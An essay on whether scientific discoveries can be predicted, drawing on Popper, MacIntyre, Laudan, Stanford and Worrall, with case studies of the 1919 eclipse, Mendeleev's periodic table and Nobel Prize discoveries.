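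Rummens and Cuypers distinguish between predicting a universe from outside and predicting it from within, as any person or computer must. If a predictor inside the universe has to announce what another system will do, and the announcement makes that system do something else, the prediction must fail, even if earlier events determine everything that happens. McDonough traces the second step of Popper's argument to his belief that the world is less like a clock than a cloud, shapeless and hard to predict for long. But even a computer as regular as a perfect clock could not print at one o'clock a result that it first reaches at two.

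Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Extending the argument from one computer to a whole society is reasonable if we treat all the scientists who share their results as a single large predictor. The argument is weakest at this step, because a forecaster and the people she is forecasting are usually not the same predictor.

### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a memorable example that he credited to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention or discovery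 that consists mainly in working out a radically new concept.

MacIntyre anticipated the objection that Jules Verne wrote about flying machines and submarines before engineers built practical ones. He answered that a flying machine is not a radically new concept, since anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two. He also distinguished rational prediction from foretelling, and compared Verne with Mother Shipton, the legendary sixteenth-century English prophetess.

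The wheel example works because anyone who can describe a wheel has mostly invented it. A scientific discovery often also requires finding out that the thing described exists. Le Verrier gave a position for Neptune before anyone had identified it as a planet, and he described Vulcan just as clearly, but only Neptune existed. MacIntyre could fairly reply that another planet was no more a radical innovation than a flying machine. If so, his argument covers fewer discoveries than it first seems to, and nobody can tell in advance how many future discoveries it covers.

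MacIntyre made a separate argument, based on logic. He thought no program could study the present state of mathematics and list some unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He thought this because the American logician Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can separate all the provable statements of a system containing arithmetic from the rest. But the program needs to pick out only some of the provable statements, and Church's theorem allows this. A program could search through every proof up to a certain length and list the statements it had proved. Popper would rightly object that this program had made the discoveries instead of predicting them. But Church's theorem also allows a program that guesses without proving anything, using indirect signs such as how mathematicians have fared with similar statements.

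MacIntyre also inferred that nobody could rationally have predicted Alan Turing's theorem of 1936, which became part of the foundation of computer science. He is right that nobody could have predicted the content of the proof. But the German mathematician David Hilbert had published the problem in 1928 and was rightly confident that mathematicians could settle it. He expected them to find a procedure for deciding which logical statements are valid, whereas Church and Turing proved that there is none.

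### Foreseeing that a problem will be solved

Hilbert's confidence shows that a prediction can be about a discovery without specifying its content. An example MacIntyre used to discuss decisions illustrates this. A chess player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same position. If he learns that his twin faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the same move as his twin, but not yet whether he will move the knight or the bishop. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that someone will find the solution to a problem without being able to say what it is.

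Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, sees no inherent problem in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, only in predicting what it will consist of. He connects this with a general trade-off between detail and security. Someone who guesses that a tree is 25 feet high can be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Forecasts about science likewise become safer as they become vaguer, and Rescher is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours.

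He also holds that the most important innovations are the least predictable, because unpredictability is part of what makes an innovation important. Some discoveries fit this claim. Louis Pasteur found that a weakened culture could protect against disease after he accidentally gave one to chickens, which fell ill, recovered and then survived a dose strong enough to kill other birds. But if surprise is part of what makes an innovation important, the claim is partly true by definition. It is also doubtful for discoveries whose importance lies in what they explain, such as the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers were looking for.

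Rescher's example of failed foresight also includes a forecast that was broadly right. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated in print about atomic bombs, and Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied that there was very probably no appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Millikan was badly wrong. Historians tend to remember such striking cases, so evidence about how often speculation like Soddy's is right has to come from forecasts checked against outcomes.

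Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* goes further and argues that Popper's first reason is a matter of definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. But this does not show that such knowledge exists. Similarly, a professor who says that his students can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to has not shown that they will fail some exam questions. The definition also leaves people able to predict correctly what scientists will accept, though their successful predictions do not count as future knowledge.

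The objection is sound against Popper's claim to have a proof. But he did write that *if* knowledge is growing, there are things nobody can anticipate, and hardly anyone denies that it is growing. Even the Mises Wire article treats it as likely that knowledge we now lack will influence history. The remaining dispute is over how much of the new knowledge will be impossible to anticipate, which logic cannot settle.

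### Other people's discoveries, probabilities and topics

Urbach's "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?" (1978) concludes that none of them is. The argument from the growth of knowledge is the hardest to reject, and the best reason for rejecting it is that being unable to predict one's own results does not prevent one from predicting someone else's. A teacher who knows a proof can often predict that a bright student will find it by Friday. No one knows the future results of science as the teacher knows the proof, but a forecaster can expect a result without knowing it. An astronomer in 1918 who thought that the eclipse expedition would probably support Einstein was predicting something that neither she nor Einstein knew.

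A defender of Popper can say that the theory already existed in 1918, at least as a conjecture, so the astronomer was not predicting new theoretical knowledge. This defence succeeds, but it limits the second step to theories nobody has thought of, and scientific knowledge also grows when scientists find out which existing conjectures are right.

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a new theory will win acceptance without describing that theory. Suppose a field has two theories, A and B, of some phenomenon. She might give A a 50 per cent chance of general acceptance in twenty years, B a 30 per cent chance, and "something nobody has yet proposed" the remaining 20 per cent. This is consistent with both Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments. Popper would ask where the 20 per cent came from, since a count of past cases helps only if the future resembles the past, an assumption that anyone who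 makes forecasts has to accept.

Forecasts of topics are easier still, because a forecaster can extrapolate a topic's past growth. Popper had a different objection to these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A law holds everywhere, while a trend depends on particular conditions and may reverse when they change. He thought that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated, stable and repetitive. So a trend in publications is useful only until something disturbs it, as a new discovery can. In 1894 no extrapolation could have predicted the hundreds of papers that physicists and doctors would write about X-rays two years later.

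Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments therefore rule out only predictions of the content of a framework that nobody has yet conceived. Forecasts of the next result, the next topic, the date of an advance and the winner among existing rivals remain logically possible, but that does not make them accurate.

Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, agrees with the logical positivists that additions to scientific knowledge must pass tests of predictive success. For anyone who holds this view, unpredictable innovation is a serious threat, because it might keep economists and sociologists from ever passing such tests. Popper's best answer is his exemption for conditional predictions. An economist can test the claim that a tax cut raises output without predicting what engineers will invent, as long as she can check afterwards that no invention interfered.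 But in a modern economy some invention usually does interfere. The exemption therefore does more to keep a predictive social science logically possible than to make it practical, and the same is true of a science of science.

### Theories that worked until scientists gave them up

Another reason for doubting forecasts about science comes from its record. In a paper of 1981, "A Confutation of Convergent Realism", Laudan attacked scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories shows that they are at least approximately true and that the things they describe exist. He listed a dozen theories that had once been successful and that scientists had since abandoned. They included:

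- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy;
- the humoral theory of medicine;
- the phlogiston theory of chemistry;
- the caloric theory of heat;
- the ether theory of light.

Larry Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things, there were half a dozen successful theories whose central terms we now think do not.

The resulting argument, known as the pessimistic induction, is that since so many successful theories have turned out false, today's successful theories probably will too. Laudan mainly wanted to show that success does not imply truth, and a few clear counterexamples are enough for that. A forecast needs much more evidence, because it depends on the proportion of successful theories that turn out false and on the assumption that this proportion will hold. Popper agreed that scientists would probably replace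 today's theories, but because he rejected induction, he could not consistently have used the record of past theories to show it.

Even if we accept the forecast that present theories will be replaced, we learn little from it about what is coming. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, objects that pessimists do not say when the replacement will happen, so they can never be proved wrong, whereas astronomers specify times. Popper would have had little respect for a prediction that can come true but cannot fail by any given date.

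The pessimistic induction therefore does not rule out any of the five kinds of foresight. It does give a reason to distrust confident predictions that whichever of today's rival frameworks wins will last. A forecaster who only wants to know which rival will be ahead in ten years can mostly ignore it. In 1760, for example, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that phlogiston theory would still be ahead in 1770.

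### Theories that nobody had thought of

The American philosopher P. Kyle Stanford shifted attention from theories to the people who make them. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the ones they held. This problem of unconceived alternatives, as he called it, is most serious where scientists support a theory by eliminating its rivals, since they can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of.

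Stanford's main cases come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, the parent's body makes the material from which the child grows. Stanford argued that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because the same inherited material had produced both. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton was developing such an idea within a few years.

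Galton's part in the story weakens Stanford's case somewhat. It matters little that one scientist misses an idea if someone else in the field thinks of it, and scientific communities are large partly for this reason. Stanford can reply that Galton missed other possibilities, as did August Weismann, the German biologist whose theory of heredity Stanford also examined. But it is hard to say how long a community must go without an idea before the idea counts as unconceived rather than just late.

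Stanford argued from history that scientists usually do not think of the theory that will replace their own. Unlike Popper, he did not claim that anticipating a new theory is logically impossible. Logic did not prevent anyone in 1868 from thinking of a common inherited material. Like Popper's argument, Stanford's concerns the content of frameworks nobody has conceived. It also affects forecasts of which rival theory will win. In the example of theories A and B, his cases are a reason to raise the 20 per cent reserved for a theory nobody has proposed, though they do not show by how much. They have little effect on forecasts of the next result, the next topic or the date of an advance, unless a new framework changes the questions.

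### What realists reply

Realists have questioned whether Laudan's examples are a fair sample. Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that a long list of successful but false theories is compatible with success being a good sign of truth. Suppose that scientists once had 1,000 theories, 100 true and 900 false, and that 90 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones were successful. Success was then a useful sign of truth, since nine in ten true theories had it and only one in ten false ones did. Over the next two centuries, scientists discover that 80 of the 90 successful false theories are false and drop them. A historian can now list 80 successful theories that turned out false, yet 90 of the 100 successful theories that survive are true.

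The numbers are invented, and a pessimist can choose others that favour his side, but they show that a list of failures is not enough, because we also need to know how many theories succeeded. Rescher makes a related point about the future. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how much there is to discover in science.

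Ludwig Fahrbach, a German philosopher, objected in 2011 that Laudan's examples are too old. The amount of research has grown roughly exponentially, and Fahrbach estimated that it doubles every fifteen to twenty years. If it doubles every twenty years, seven-eighths of all the research done by 2010 was done after 1950. Scientists had abandoned nearly all the theories on Laudan's list by the early twentieth century, and many of the best theories since then, such as the atomic theory of matter and the germ theory of disease, have survived an enormous increase in testing. Fahrbach concluded that the typical successful theory has been stable.

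He is right that a fair sample would contain far more recent science than Laudan's list does. But a physicist in 1890 could have used the same argument, since research had been doubling then too, and she would have been wrong about the ether. More papers also do not necessarily mean more severe tests of the basic theories, because many papers take those theories for granted. Stanford adds that professional careers, peer review and government funding may make scientists today less likely than their predecessors to look for fundamental alternatives.

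The British philosopher John Worrall made the reply that matters most for foresight. In "Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?" (1989), he argued that the equations of a successful theory tend to survive when its picture of the world does not. His example was Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and from this he derived how much light a transparent surface such as glass reflects. If light arrives at an angle i and bends to an angle r inside the glass, the ratio of the reflected wave's amplitude to the incoming wave's is, apart from sign,

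sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) for light polarised at right angles to the plane of the rays, and

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r) for light polarised within that plane.

For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees. Squaring the ratios gives the share of the energy reflected, which is about 9 per cent in the first case and less than 1 per cent in the second. James Clerk Maxwell later explained light as a wave in the electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually gave up the ether, but Maxwell's theory yields exactly the same two formulas.

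If Worrall is right, we can foresee part of a framework that nobody has yet conceived. A physicist in 1830 could have predicted that any successor to Fresnel's theory would give the same reflections, at least approximately, but not that light would turn out to have anything to do with electricity. The prediction about reflections is close to Popper's requirement that a new theory explain the old one's successes, but Worrall adds that the mathematical relations often survive along with the numbers they predict. Fresnel's case is unusually favourable because Maxwell's theory took over the equations unchanged. More often, as with Newton's mechanics and relativity, the old equations survive only as approximations. Critics add that scientists can tell which parts of a theory were structure worth keeping only after they have its successor. In 1830, most of Fresnel's followers thought his ether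 was as necessary to the theory as his formulas.

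## Tests against the history of science

Laudan, Stanford and Worrall each supported a general claim about science with historical episodes that suited it, as Kuhn and Lakatos had done before them. Anyone who disagreed could usually find an episode that suited the opposite claim. In a fairer test, historians would check each claim against cases its author had not chosen.

Lakatos proposed his own test for theories of scientific rationality, in which philosophers would reconstruct past episodes as they would have gone if scientists had followed a given theory, then compare the result with what happened. The best theory would show the largest share of actual history to be rational. His colleagues tried this in a volume of studies published in 1976. In it, Peter Clark argued that the programme explaining heat as the motion of particles was progressive at first, degenerated after 1880 and recovered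 after 1905. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, objects that Clark used Lakatos's theory to judge the physicists instead of testing it, so nothing Clark found could have counted against the theory.

### Thirty-two claims and sixteen cases

Larry Laudan began a more systematic test in the 1980s at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, with the historians Rachel Laudan and Arthur Donovan and several colleagues. They collected about 250 claims about how science changes from the writings of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan himself, and published them in 1986. To make the claims comparable, they put them in a single vocabulary, with "guiding assumptions" replacing paradigms, research programmes and research traditions. They then commissioned tests of 32 of the claims.

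*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan and Laudan, 1988) contains sixteen case studies, ranging in time from Galileo's support for Copernicus to the theory that unified electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. The editors sensibly included failed ideas as well as successful ones, such as polywater and the theory that the Earth is expanding.

Four of the claims give an idea of the results:

- Scientists work within large-scale guiding assumptions. The editors upheld this for the physical sciences.
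- Anomalies matter little to scientists who accept the guiding assumptions. The editors found no foundation for this.
- Scientists judge a theory by its ability to solve problems it was not invented to solve. The editors rejected the supposed importance of novel predictions.
- When guiding assumptions change, younger scientists switch first and the rest soon follow, except for a few elderly holdouts. C. E. Perrin tested this on 69 chemists in eighteenth-century France. He compared their ages in 1785 with their ages when they first put on record that they accepted the main parts of Lavoisier's oxygen theory, and the results went against the claim.

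The tests did not favour Popper, Kuhn or Lakatos overall. Kuhn and Lakatos were right that scientists work within lasting frameworks, but Popper was closer to the truth about how seriously scientists take failed predictions. Popper and Lakatos both gave novel predictions more weight than scientists do. Popper could answer that he was recommending a standard, and that scientists who ignore it are making a mistake.

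### Objections to the project

The Laudans later wrote that the project's impact was limited. Critics gave several reasons to distrust its results. The philosopher James Cushing found the idea of testing theories of science appealing, but after comparing groups of the claims with recent theoretical physics in *The justification and selection of scientific theories* (1989), he concluded that such tests might be largely inconclusive.

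Paul Dumouchel, another philosopher, objected that the editors had separated the claims from the theories they came from, and had never explained how the result of testing a claim should affect the theory. Kuhn, for example, expected scientists to disregard anomalies during normal science and to worry about them during a crisis. A historian who finds scientists worried about an anomaly has evidence against the claim that anomalies matter little, but the finding fits Kuhn's theory if the field was in crisis. Duhem's problem thus arises for theories of science too, because we can derive a prediction about a field from Kuhn's theory only by assuming which stage the field has reached.

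Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, summarises the editors' defence. They admitted that isolating the claims distorted the theories, but they wanted to know how science works, regardless of who had said what about it. They started from hypotheses because scientists had worked that way for centuries, and they expected the case studies to refine the claims more often than settle them. The philosopher Thomas Nickles doubted that there was a general pattern to find, since the most useful methods nearly always depend on the context and the subject. The editors held that nobody could know this without first making a sustained effort to find one.

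This is a reasonable defence of trying, but the choice of cases is harder to defend. All sixteen come from physics, chemistry and geology. The editors noted that studies of biology showed more confusion about the units of change, which was a practical reason to begin elsewhere but is also a reason to doubt that the results hold for biology. Only three chapters focus mainly on empirical difficulties, two on physics around Newton's time and one on fermentation. That is very little evidence for a verdict on how scientists in general treat anomalies.

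The verdict on novel predictions is easier to check, because historians have studied two famous examples closely.

### The eclipse of 1919

Popper recalled that the eclipse measurements of 1919 had led him to his criterion of falsifiability. They tested a revised prediction. Einstein first calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.87 seconds of arc, and a German expedition went to the Crimea to test this during the eclipse of 21 August 1914. War broke out, and the Russians arrested the astronomers. Accurate measurements would have shown a deflection twice as large. Einstein revised his theory and in November 1915 predicted 1.74 seconds. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* remarks that it was perhaps fortunate that the earlier attempts had failed.

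Arthur Eddington, the British astronomer, observed the eclipse of 29 May 1919 from the island of Principe, off West Africa, and announced on 6 November that the results agreed with Einstein's new figure for the bending of starlight by the Sun. General relativity had already explained the orbit of Mercury. But Einstein had also predicted that gravity would shift the Sun's light towards the red, and according to the *Introduction to Volume 9* of his collected papers, at the start of 1919 nearly all the specialists thought their measurements conflicted with this. Light bending therefore became "something of a deciding vote", in the words of American Scientist's *Judging Einstein*. It would have had some of this importance even if astronomers had known about it for years.

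In *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, the historian Stephen Brush (1999) examined whether scientists gave light bending extra credit because Einstein had predicted it. He compared what they wrote about it with what they wrote about Mercury's orbit, a puzzle known before Einstein's theory. In the first two or three years after the light-bending result was announced, most physicists who published comments counted the two results equally. Those who preferred light bending did so because they thought its data more definite. Over the next two decades, experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, because astronomers could measure it more accurately and Einstein's calculation of it drew on a deeper part of his theory.

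Physicists often write that a theory "predicts" a fact when they mean only that the fact follows from it. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, gives the example of the "three predictions" of general relativity, one of which is the motion of Mercury.

Brush also explains why an old fact can be better evidence than a new one. Newtonian explanations of Mercury's orbit had already failed, but almost nobody had yet tried to explain light bending, so a better explanation than Einstein's might still turn up. Some critics suggested that an extended solar atmosphere was refracting the starlight. Supporters of relativity needed several years to rule out such proposals. They rejected this one because an atmosphere that dense would slow the comets that pass through it. Light bending became secure evidence only once the alternatives had failed, and by then it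 no longer mattered when astronomers had first observed it.

In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave light bending extra weight for being new. The astronomer Donald Menzel did the same in 1929. The physicist Arthur Compton argued that he deserved more credit for predicting how X-rays scatter from electrons than Einstein did for explaining the photoelectric effect, an effect physicists already knew. Neither physicists nor historians have endorsed his claim.

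Brush concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because light bending and Mercury's orbit differ in data quality and theoretical importance as well as in timing. His sources also show only the reasons scientists gave in print. But he makes a strong case that few of them gave novelty as a reason. He thinks the main value of a successful prediction is publicity. The eclipse results forced physicists to take seriously a theory that many had ignored or rejected.

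The 1919 eclipse test was also less decisive than Popper supposed. Coles (2001), in *Einstein, Eddington and the 1919 Eclipse*, notes that people tend to forget how controversial the results were. Eddington already believed the theory before he sailed, and some astronomers suspected him of choosing the data that fitted it. Heber Curtis, an American astronomer who disliked relativity, had a plate from a 1918 eclipse that agreed very well with Einstein's figure, but he averaged it with another that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong. In April 1923, Robert Trumpler and W. W. Campbell provided a more trusted confirmation from measurements they had made in Australia the year before. When a student asked Einstein how he would have reacted if the 1919 result had gone against him, he said he would have been "sorry for the dear Lord", because the theory was correct.

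### Mendeleev's missing elements

Brush had looked at several episodes without finding scientists who gave much extra credit for novelty. In 1996 he concluded that chemists' reception of the periodic table was an exception.

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and saw that similar properties recurred at intervals. He left gaps for undiscovered elements and gave three of them estimated weights of 45, 68 and 70. In 1871 he described these three in detail, calling them eka-boron, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon. Chemists discovered gallium (his eka-aluminium, with an atomic weight of about 69) in 1875, scandium (eka-boron, about 45) in 1879 and germanium (eka-silicon, about 72) in 1886.

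Mendeleev's basic method for estimating a property of an element was to average the values for its four neighbours in the periodic table. Selenium, for example, stands between arsenic (75) and bromine (80) in its row and between sulphur (32) and tellurium (127.5) in its column. The average of these atomic weights is 78.6, close to the weight chemists had already measured, 79. However, Scerri and Worrall (2001) show in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that he did not always follow this rule. It gives 70.9 for gallium, but he published "about 69", which was closer to the true value. He did not explain the change, so nobody else could have reproduced all his forecasts from his stated method.

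The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1988 that chemists were sceptical until they found gallium and scandium, two of the three elements Mendeleev had predicted, and that they then confidently expected the third. Mendeleev's 1871 table already contained 62 elements, so Maher reasoned that two more would hardly explain this new confidence unless chemists gave special weight to facts a theory had predicted. The philosopher Peter Lipton drew the same lesson. Both cited the Royal Society's award of its Davy Medal to Mendeleev in 1882, after the first two discoveries. If they were right, two predictions did more to convince chemists of the table than 62 accommodations, the philosophers' term for cases in which a theory fits facts already known.

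The medal is poor evidence that the Royal Society was rewarding Mendeleev's predictions. Scerri and Worrall point out that the Society gave it jointly to Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had drawn up essentially the same table and predicted no new elements. In its citation the Society praised the "marvellous regularity" among known elements without mentioning new ones. The discoverer of gallium, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, was unaware of Mendeleev's prediction. He could as easily have found gallium in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table, and it would be odd if the element had then given the table less support.

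Brush counted 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 that mentioned the periodic law, of which 65 mentioned the successful predictions. Of 244 chemistry textbooks from the same years, 76 mentioned the law and 43 of these mentioned the predictions. He concluded that a predicted element counted for more than a known one, but "not thirty-one times as much", as it would have to if two predicted elements outweighed 62 known ones. He thought chemists had three main reasons for accepting the law. In order of importance, these were its fit with the known elements, its success in correcting their atomic weights, and its prediction of new elements.

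Scerri and Worrall reply that if predictions had been especially persuasive, far fewer authors would have left them out. This is a fair objection to Maher but a weaker one against Brush's moderate conclusion. Brush's count begins four years before the discovery of gallium, so the earliest authors had no successful prediction to mention. Of the 32 textbooks from 1886 to 1890 that presented the law, 24 mentioned the predictions. That is a lot of attention for three elements out of more than sixty, although an author may mention a striking fact without thinking it the best evidence.

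Argon is the strongest evidence on the other side. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay reported this unreactive gas in 1895, and its atomic weight of about 40 did not fit any gap in the periodic table. Some chemists tried to save the table by supposing that argon's molecules contained several atoms bound unusually tightly. Mendeleev suspected that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Few took these ideas seriously, because the only reason to believe them was that they would save the table.

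Chemists eventually solved the problem by adding a new group for argon, helium and similar gases. They could check this solution independently, though it may look just as contrived. Each gas's atomic weight had to place it between a halogen, such as chlorine, and an alkali metal, such as potassium, without disturbing the pattern of the other elements. In 1897 Ramsay argued that the group needed another gas, with an atomic weight of 20, and the next year he and Morris Travers discovered neon. Mendeleev called the new group a "glorious confirmation" of his law, and other chemists seem to have rated it as highly as the predicted elements.

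Scerri and Worrall conclude that a fact fully supports a theory if nobody had to use it to adjust the theory, no matter when the fact was discovered. This is close to Zahar's definition of novelty, and it explains why chemists welcomed the new group but not the three-atom nitrogen. Pulkkinen (2018), in *The Value of Completeness*, argues that the episode supports neither side of the dispute, because Mendeleev could not have made his predictions without first fitting in the known elements. He was guided partly by a row of the table listing the types of oxide that the elements form.

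### Mendeleev's record as a forecaster

Mendeleev also made many predictions that people now seldom mention. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, counts five successes besides the famous three, among them the elements now called technetium and francium, which Mendeleev had mentioned only in passing. Five other elements he predicted do not exist. He also predicted that the ether was an element lighter than hydrogen, and he accepted coronium, a supposed gas in the Sun's outer atmosphere. This makes eight successes and seven failures in all, and Scerri has described a success rate of about half as not outstanding.

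Stewart thinks this verdict is too harsh. He attributes the five failures to a single mistake. Mendeleev's table had no proper place for the lanthanides, a run of very similar metals, so he left gaps there that no new element could fill. Stewart also sets aside the ether and coronium, because he thinks Mendeleev's reasoning did not connect them with any known element. This exclusion is unconvincing, because Scerri and Worrall show that Mendeleev calculated the ether's atomic weight, 0.17, by extrapolating the ratios between the weights of the noble gases, and he thought it impossible to deny that such light elements existed.

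Even Mendeleev's best predictions contained errors. He expected gallium to melt at a temperature between the melting points of aluminium and indium, but it melts at 30 degrees Celsius, far below either. When Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, Mendeleev at first suggested that it was a different missing element, eka-cadmium. Meyer and another chemist, Viktor von Richter, recognised it as eka-silicon.

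Mendeleev's record shows that scientists can sometimes describe a discovery years in advance. He did best where he had known elements on several sides of a gap, and badly where his table had the wrong shape or where he predicted elements lighter than any in it. In 1871 nobody could have told from the table alone where its shape was wrong. Chemists who had seen gallium and scandium discovered as predicted had good reason to expect germanium, but they would have been wrong to trust all his other predictions equally.

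### What a case can show

In *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, the philosopher of biology David Hull applies Popper's asymmetry to general claims about science. In principle, a historian can refute such a claim with a single case but can never confirm it that way. For example, the claim that scientists with incommensurable paradigms cannot contradict each other faces a counterexample in the nineteenth-century dispute over the age of the Earth. Geologists and evolutionists differed from physicists in their methods, values and model problems, yet the two groups clearly disagreed about the Earth's age. Darwin estimated that the wearing away of a single stratum had taken 250 million years, while the physicists struggled to allow that much time for the whole history of the planet.

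Hull adds that such refutations rarely settle anything in practice. Critics can dispute how the historian described the case, and authors usually hedge their claims, as Kuhn did when he called communication across a revolution partial. To test the hedged version, a researcher must find out whether misunderstanding is more common between paradigms than within them. Hull tried this in his own research and found misunderstanding about equally common in both cases.

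The evidence on novel predictions has the same limits. Tolman and Menzel's example refutes the claim that scientists never give extra credit for novelty, and the reception of argon refutes the claim that only predictions made in advance impress them. But two famous cases from physics and chemistry are a poor basis for estimating how often scientists care about novelty.

McAllister's main criticism of *Scrutinizing Science* is that nearly all of its 32 claims concern how one quantity varies with another, such as a scientist's age and the speed of conversion, and testing them requires many instances. The Laudans and Donovan ruled out experiments because nobody can manipulate the past. McAllister replies that researchers can compare large groups without manipulating anything, as Perrin did in the project's own volume. Perrin followed a 1978 study by Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond of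 how 67 British scientists responded to Darwin's *Origin of Species* in the decade after its publication in 1859. Those who came to accept evolution averaged 39.6 years old in 1859, and those who did not averaged 48.1. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance, and among those who accepted evolution, the older scientists changed their minds as quickly as the younger ones.

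A single detailed case can still suggest what to count. McAllister's model is John Snow, a London physician who investigated cholera in the 1850s. Snow began by studying a few Londoners closely. He noticed that the disease seemed to attack the gut first and that few people in buildings with a private water supply caught it. He therefore suspected contaminated water, and then compared the number of cases across many households with different supplies.

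A forecaster needs the kind of evidence that Snow collected in his second step. She wants to know how often a crisis leads to a revolution, or how often a well-supported prediction comes true, and she cannot learn this from cases that historians chose because they were interesting. Eight of Mendeleev's fifteen predictions succeeded, but that rate is for one man only, and it rises to eight in eleven if his five missing elements count as a single mistake.

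## Discoveries that were expected, surprising or made twice

In "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery" (*Science*, June 1962), Kuhn divided most discoveries into those that theory had predicted before anyone observed them and those that scientists observed before they could say what they were. Gallium belongs to the first kind, because Mendeleev described it four years before a chemist found it, and oxygen to the second, because Priestley collected it without knowing what it was. If we knew what share of important discoveries were expected, we would know roughly how often a forecaster could have had a basis for a prediction.

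### Kuhn's distinction

Kuhn's examples of expected discoveries included radio waves and the neutrino. Maxwell's equations implied that electromagnetic waves much longer than light should exist, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. In such cases physicists know what they are looking for, so Kuhn wrote that the discovery is an "occasion only for congratulations, not for surprise". The philosopher Samuel Schindler explains in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* that Kuhn thought historians could date these discoveries exactly if enough records survived, and that scientists seldom quarrelled over who had made them.

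X-rays were a surprise. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays, which appear when a current passes through a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. He noticed that a chemically coated screen glowed whenever the tube discharged. The physics of the day neither predicted X-rays nor ruled them out, but they shocked physicists, who had used such tubes for years without allowing for the radiation they gave off and now had to redo some earlier experiments.

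Schindler (2015), in *Scientific Discovery*, gives a clearer example than oxygen of why a surprising discovery takes time. In 1958 the geophysicist Ronald Mason published measurements of magnetism on the Pacific floor, where he and Arthur Raff had found long, alternating bands of stronger and weaker magnetism. They tried to explain only the stronger bands, because they had no reason to think the weaker ones meant anything. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, explained both. Molten rock rises along the ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it hardens, and spreads outwards. The bands alternate because the field has reversed many times.

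Kuhn admitted that some discoveries are neither clearly expected nor clearly surprising. Carl Anderson found the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, in 1932 without much help from theory. At about the same time, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini found it with the help of Paul Dirac's equation, which predicted it, but they published after Anderson. So some scientists can expect a discovery that others don't.

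### Thirty-three Nobel Prize discoveries

Schindler, in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, tested Kuhn's distinction on the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024. The 53 prizes came with 71 citations, short summaries of the achievements honoured, because one prize can honour two achievements. Schindler kept the 33 citations for discovering a new kind of thing, such as a particle, or a new property of a known kind. He excluded the 27 for instruments and techniques, the 10 for general theoretical work and the 1 for modelling the climate.

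For each of the 33 discoveries, he recorded when scientists first made the observation and when someone first gave an explanation that was at least partly correct. He classed the discovery as expected if the explanation came first. He then checked whether the Nobel Foundation's press releases and background documents described the discovery as expected, surprising or revolutionary. A second person coded the documents independently. The two coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.86 for "expected" or "surprising" and 0.83 for "revolutionary".

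| | Surprising discoveries | Expected discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | 14 |
| Nobel documents describe them as surprising | 19 | 1 |
| Nobel documents describe them as expected | 0 | 13 |
| Nobel documents describe them as revolutionary | 14 (74%) | 7 (50%) |
| Median years between observation and explanation | 1 | 38 |
| Median years from completed discovery to prize | 15.5 | 7 |

The only mismatch was the quantum Hall effect. Physicists had expected the electrical conductivity of very thin layers to change in steps, but they were astonished by how precise the steps were.

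Of the 33 discoveries, 14 (42 per cent) were expected. If we treat the 33 as a random sample of important discoveries in physics, the 95 per cent interval for the share that theory predicted runs from about 27 to 59 per cent.

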